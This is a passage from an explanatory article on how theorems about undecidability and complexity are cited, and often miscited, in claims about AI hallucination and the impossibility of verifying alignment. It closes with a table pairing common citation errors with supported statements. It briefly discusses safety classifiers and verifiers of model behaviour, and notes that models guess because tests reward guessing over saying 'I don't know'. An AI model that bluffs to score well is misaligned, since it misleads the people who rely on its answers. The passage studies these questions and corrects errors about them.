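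Kalai and colleagues assume for simplicity that the set of plausible texts is finite, so their argument applies to finite models and does not rely on undecidability. It also gives an approximate error rate, which the diagonal argument cannot do. They attribute the errors that remain after further training largely to tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so that a model scores better by guessing. Changing how the tests award points could reduce these errors, but it would not affect a computability theorem.

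### Versions for general readers

Reports of this research often stated the opposite of what it found. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports OpenAI as saying that language models will always hallucinate. This has some basis, since OpenAI's post says that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions are unanswerable, but a model that leaves those questions unanswered is not hallucinating.

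*Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, the Illinois Tech library's guide for students and researchers, says we now know that hallucinations are inevitable. Its notes cite the paper by Kalai and colleagues and a news article whose headline says OpenAI admitted the errors were mathematically inevitable. The guide's advice to check facts is sensible whether or not hallucinations are inevitable, because current models make mistakes.

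A mirrored copy of the Wikipedia article *Outer alignment* also cites Melo and colleagues, and gives constitutional classifiers (trained filters that block harmful outputs) as an example of systems that are "provably aligned by construction". Melo and colleagues compare these classifiers to their judge, but they say that learning-based methods lack provable guarantees. They also stress that a system guaranteed to halt may still be misaligned.

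Some essays call alignment impossible without relying on computability. In Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan calls alignment "a fool's errand" but names scale as the basic issue, using chess as an illustration. Chess has far more possible games than anyone could examine, but if the rules limit the length of every game, the number of games is finite and an algorithm could in principle answer any question about them. Arvan's argument is about the number of possibilities and how few of them people can test, so undecidability results are irrelevant to it, as are objections to the use of Rice's theorem.

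Some people on internet forums make a shorter argument that because a machine might run forever, nobody can prove it will never do something catastrophic, and alignment is therefore impossible. Running forever does not rule out such a proof, since some programs that run forever are easy to prove harmless.

### Recurring errors and careful citations

Most of these mistakes come from citing a correct theorem but leaving out a condition. The table pairs each mistake with a statement that the evidence supports.

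| Error | Example | Supported statement |
|---|---|---|
| Applying theorems about growing precision or context to deployed models | Agarwal, March version | Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time verifier is sound and complete for all ReLU networks |
| Applying Rice's theorem to a network's internals | Agarwal, March version | Rice's theorem covers properties of the function that a program computes |
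| Assuming that a slow enough verifier can always be sound and complete | Agarwal, both versions | This is true for ReLU networks but not for an undecidable class |
| Expecting a guarantee of halting to make verification practical | Melo and colleagues | A time limit shortens each run but leaves the number of inputs unchanged |
| Confusing a model's worst input with the worst model in a class | Großmann | Some models are hard to verify, and a particular one may not be |
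| Inferring from infinitely many errors that errors are not negligible | Xu and colleagues | The theorem places no lower limit on how often errors occur |
| Reporting a source as saying the opposite | The Decoder, on OpenAI | A model can avoid some errors by declining to answer |

Several of the same papers also cite these results carefully. In the May version, Agarwal writes that deployed language models are not Turing-complete "in the strict sense required by Rice's Theorem" because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. Xu and colleagues, despite their title, limit one of their practical conclusions to models that learn only from input-output pairs and are used as general problem solvers. When Suzuki and colleagues present their positive result, they also state that it requires an enormous amount of data.

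A citation could combine Großmann's caveat about worst cases with Agarwal's remark about deployed models: "Verifying alignment is undecidable for transformers whose precision or context can grow without limit, and NP-hard for ReLU networks. Neither result shows that a particular deployed model is hard to verify."
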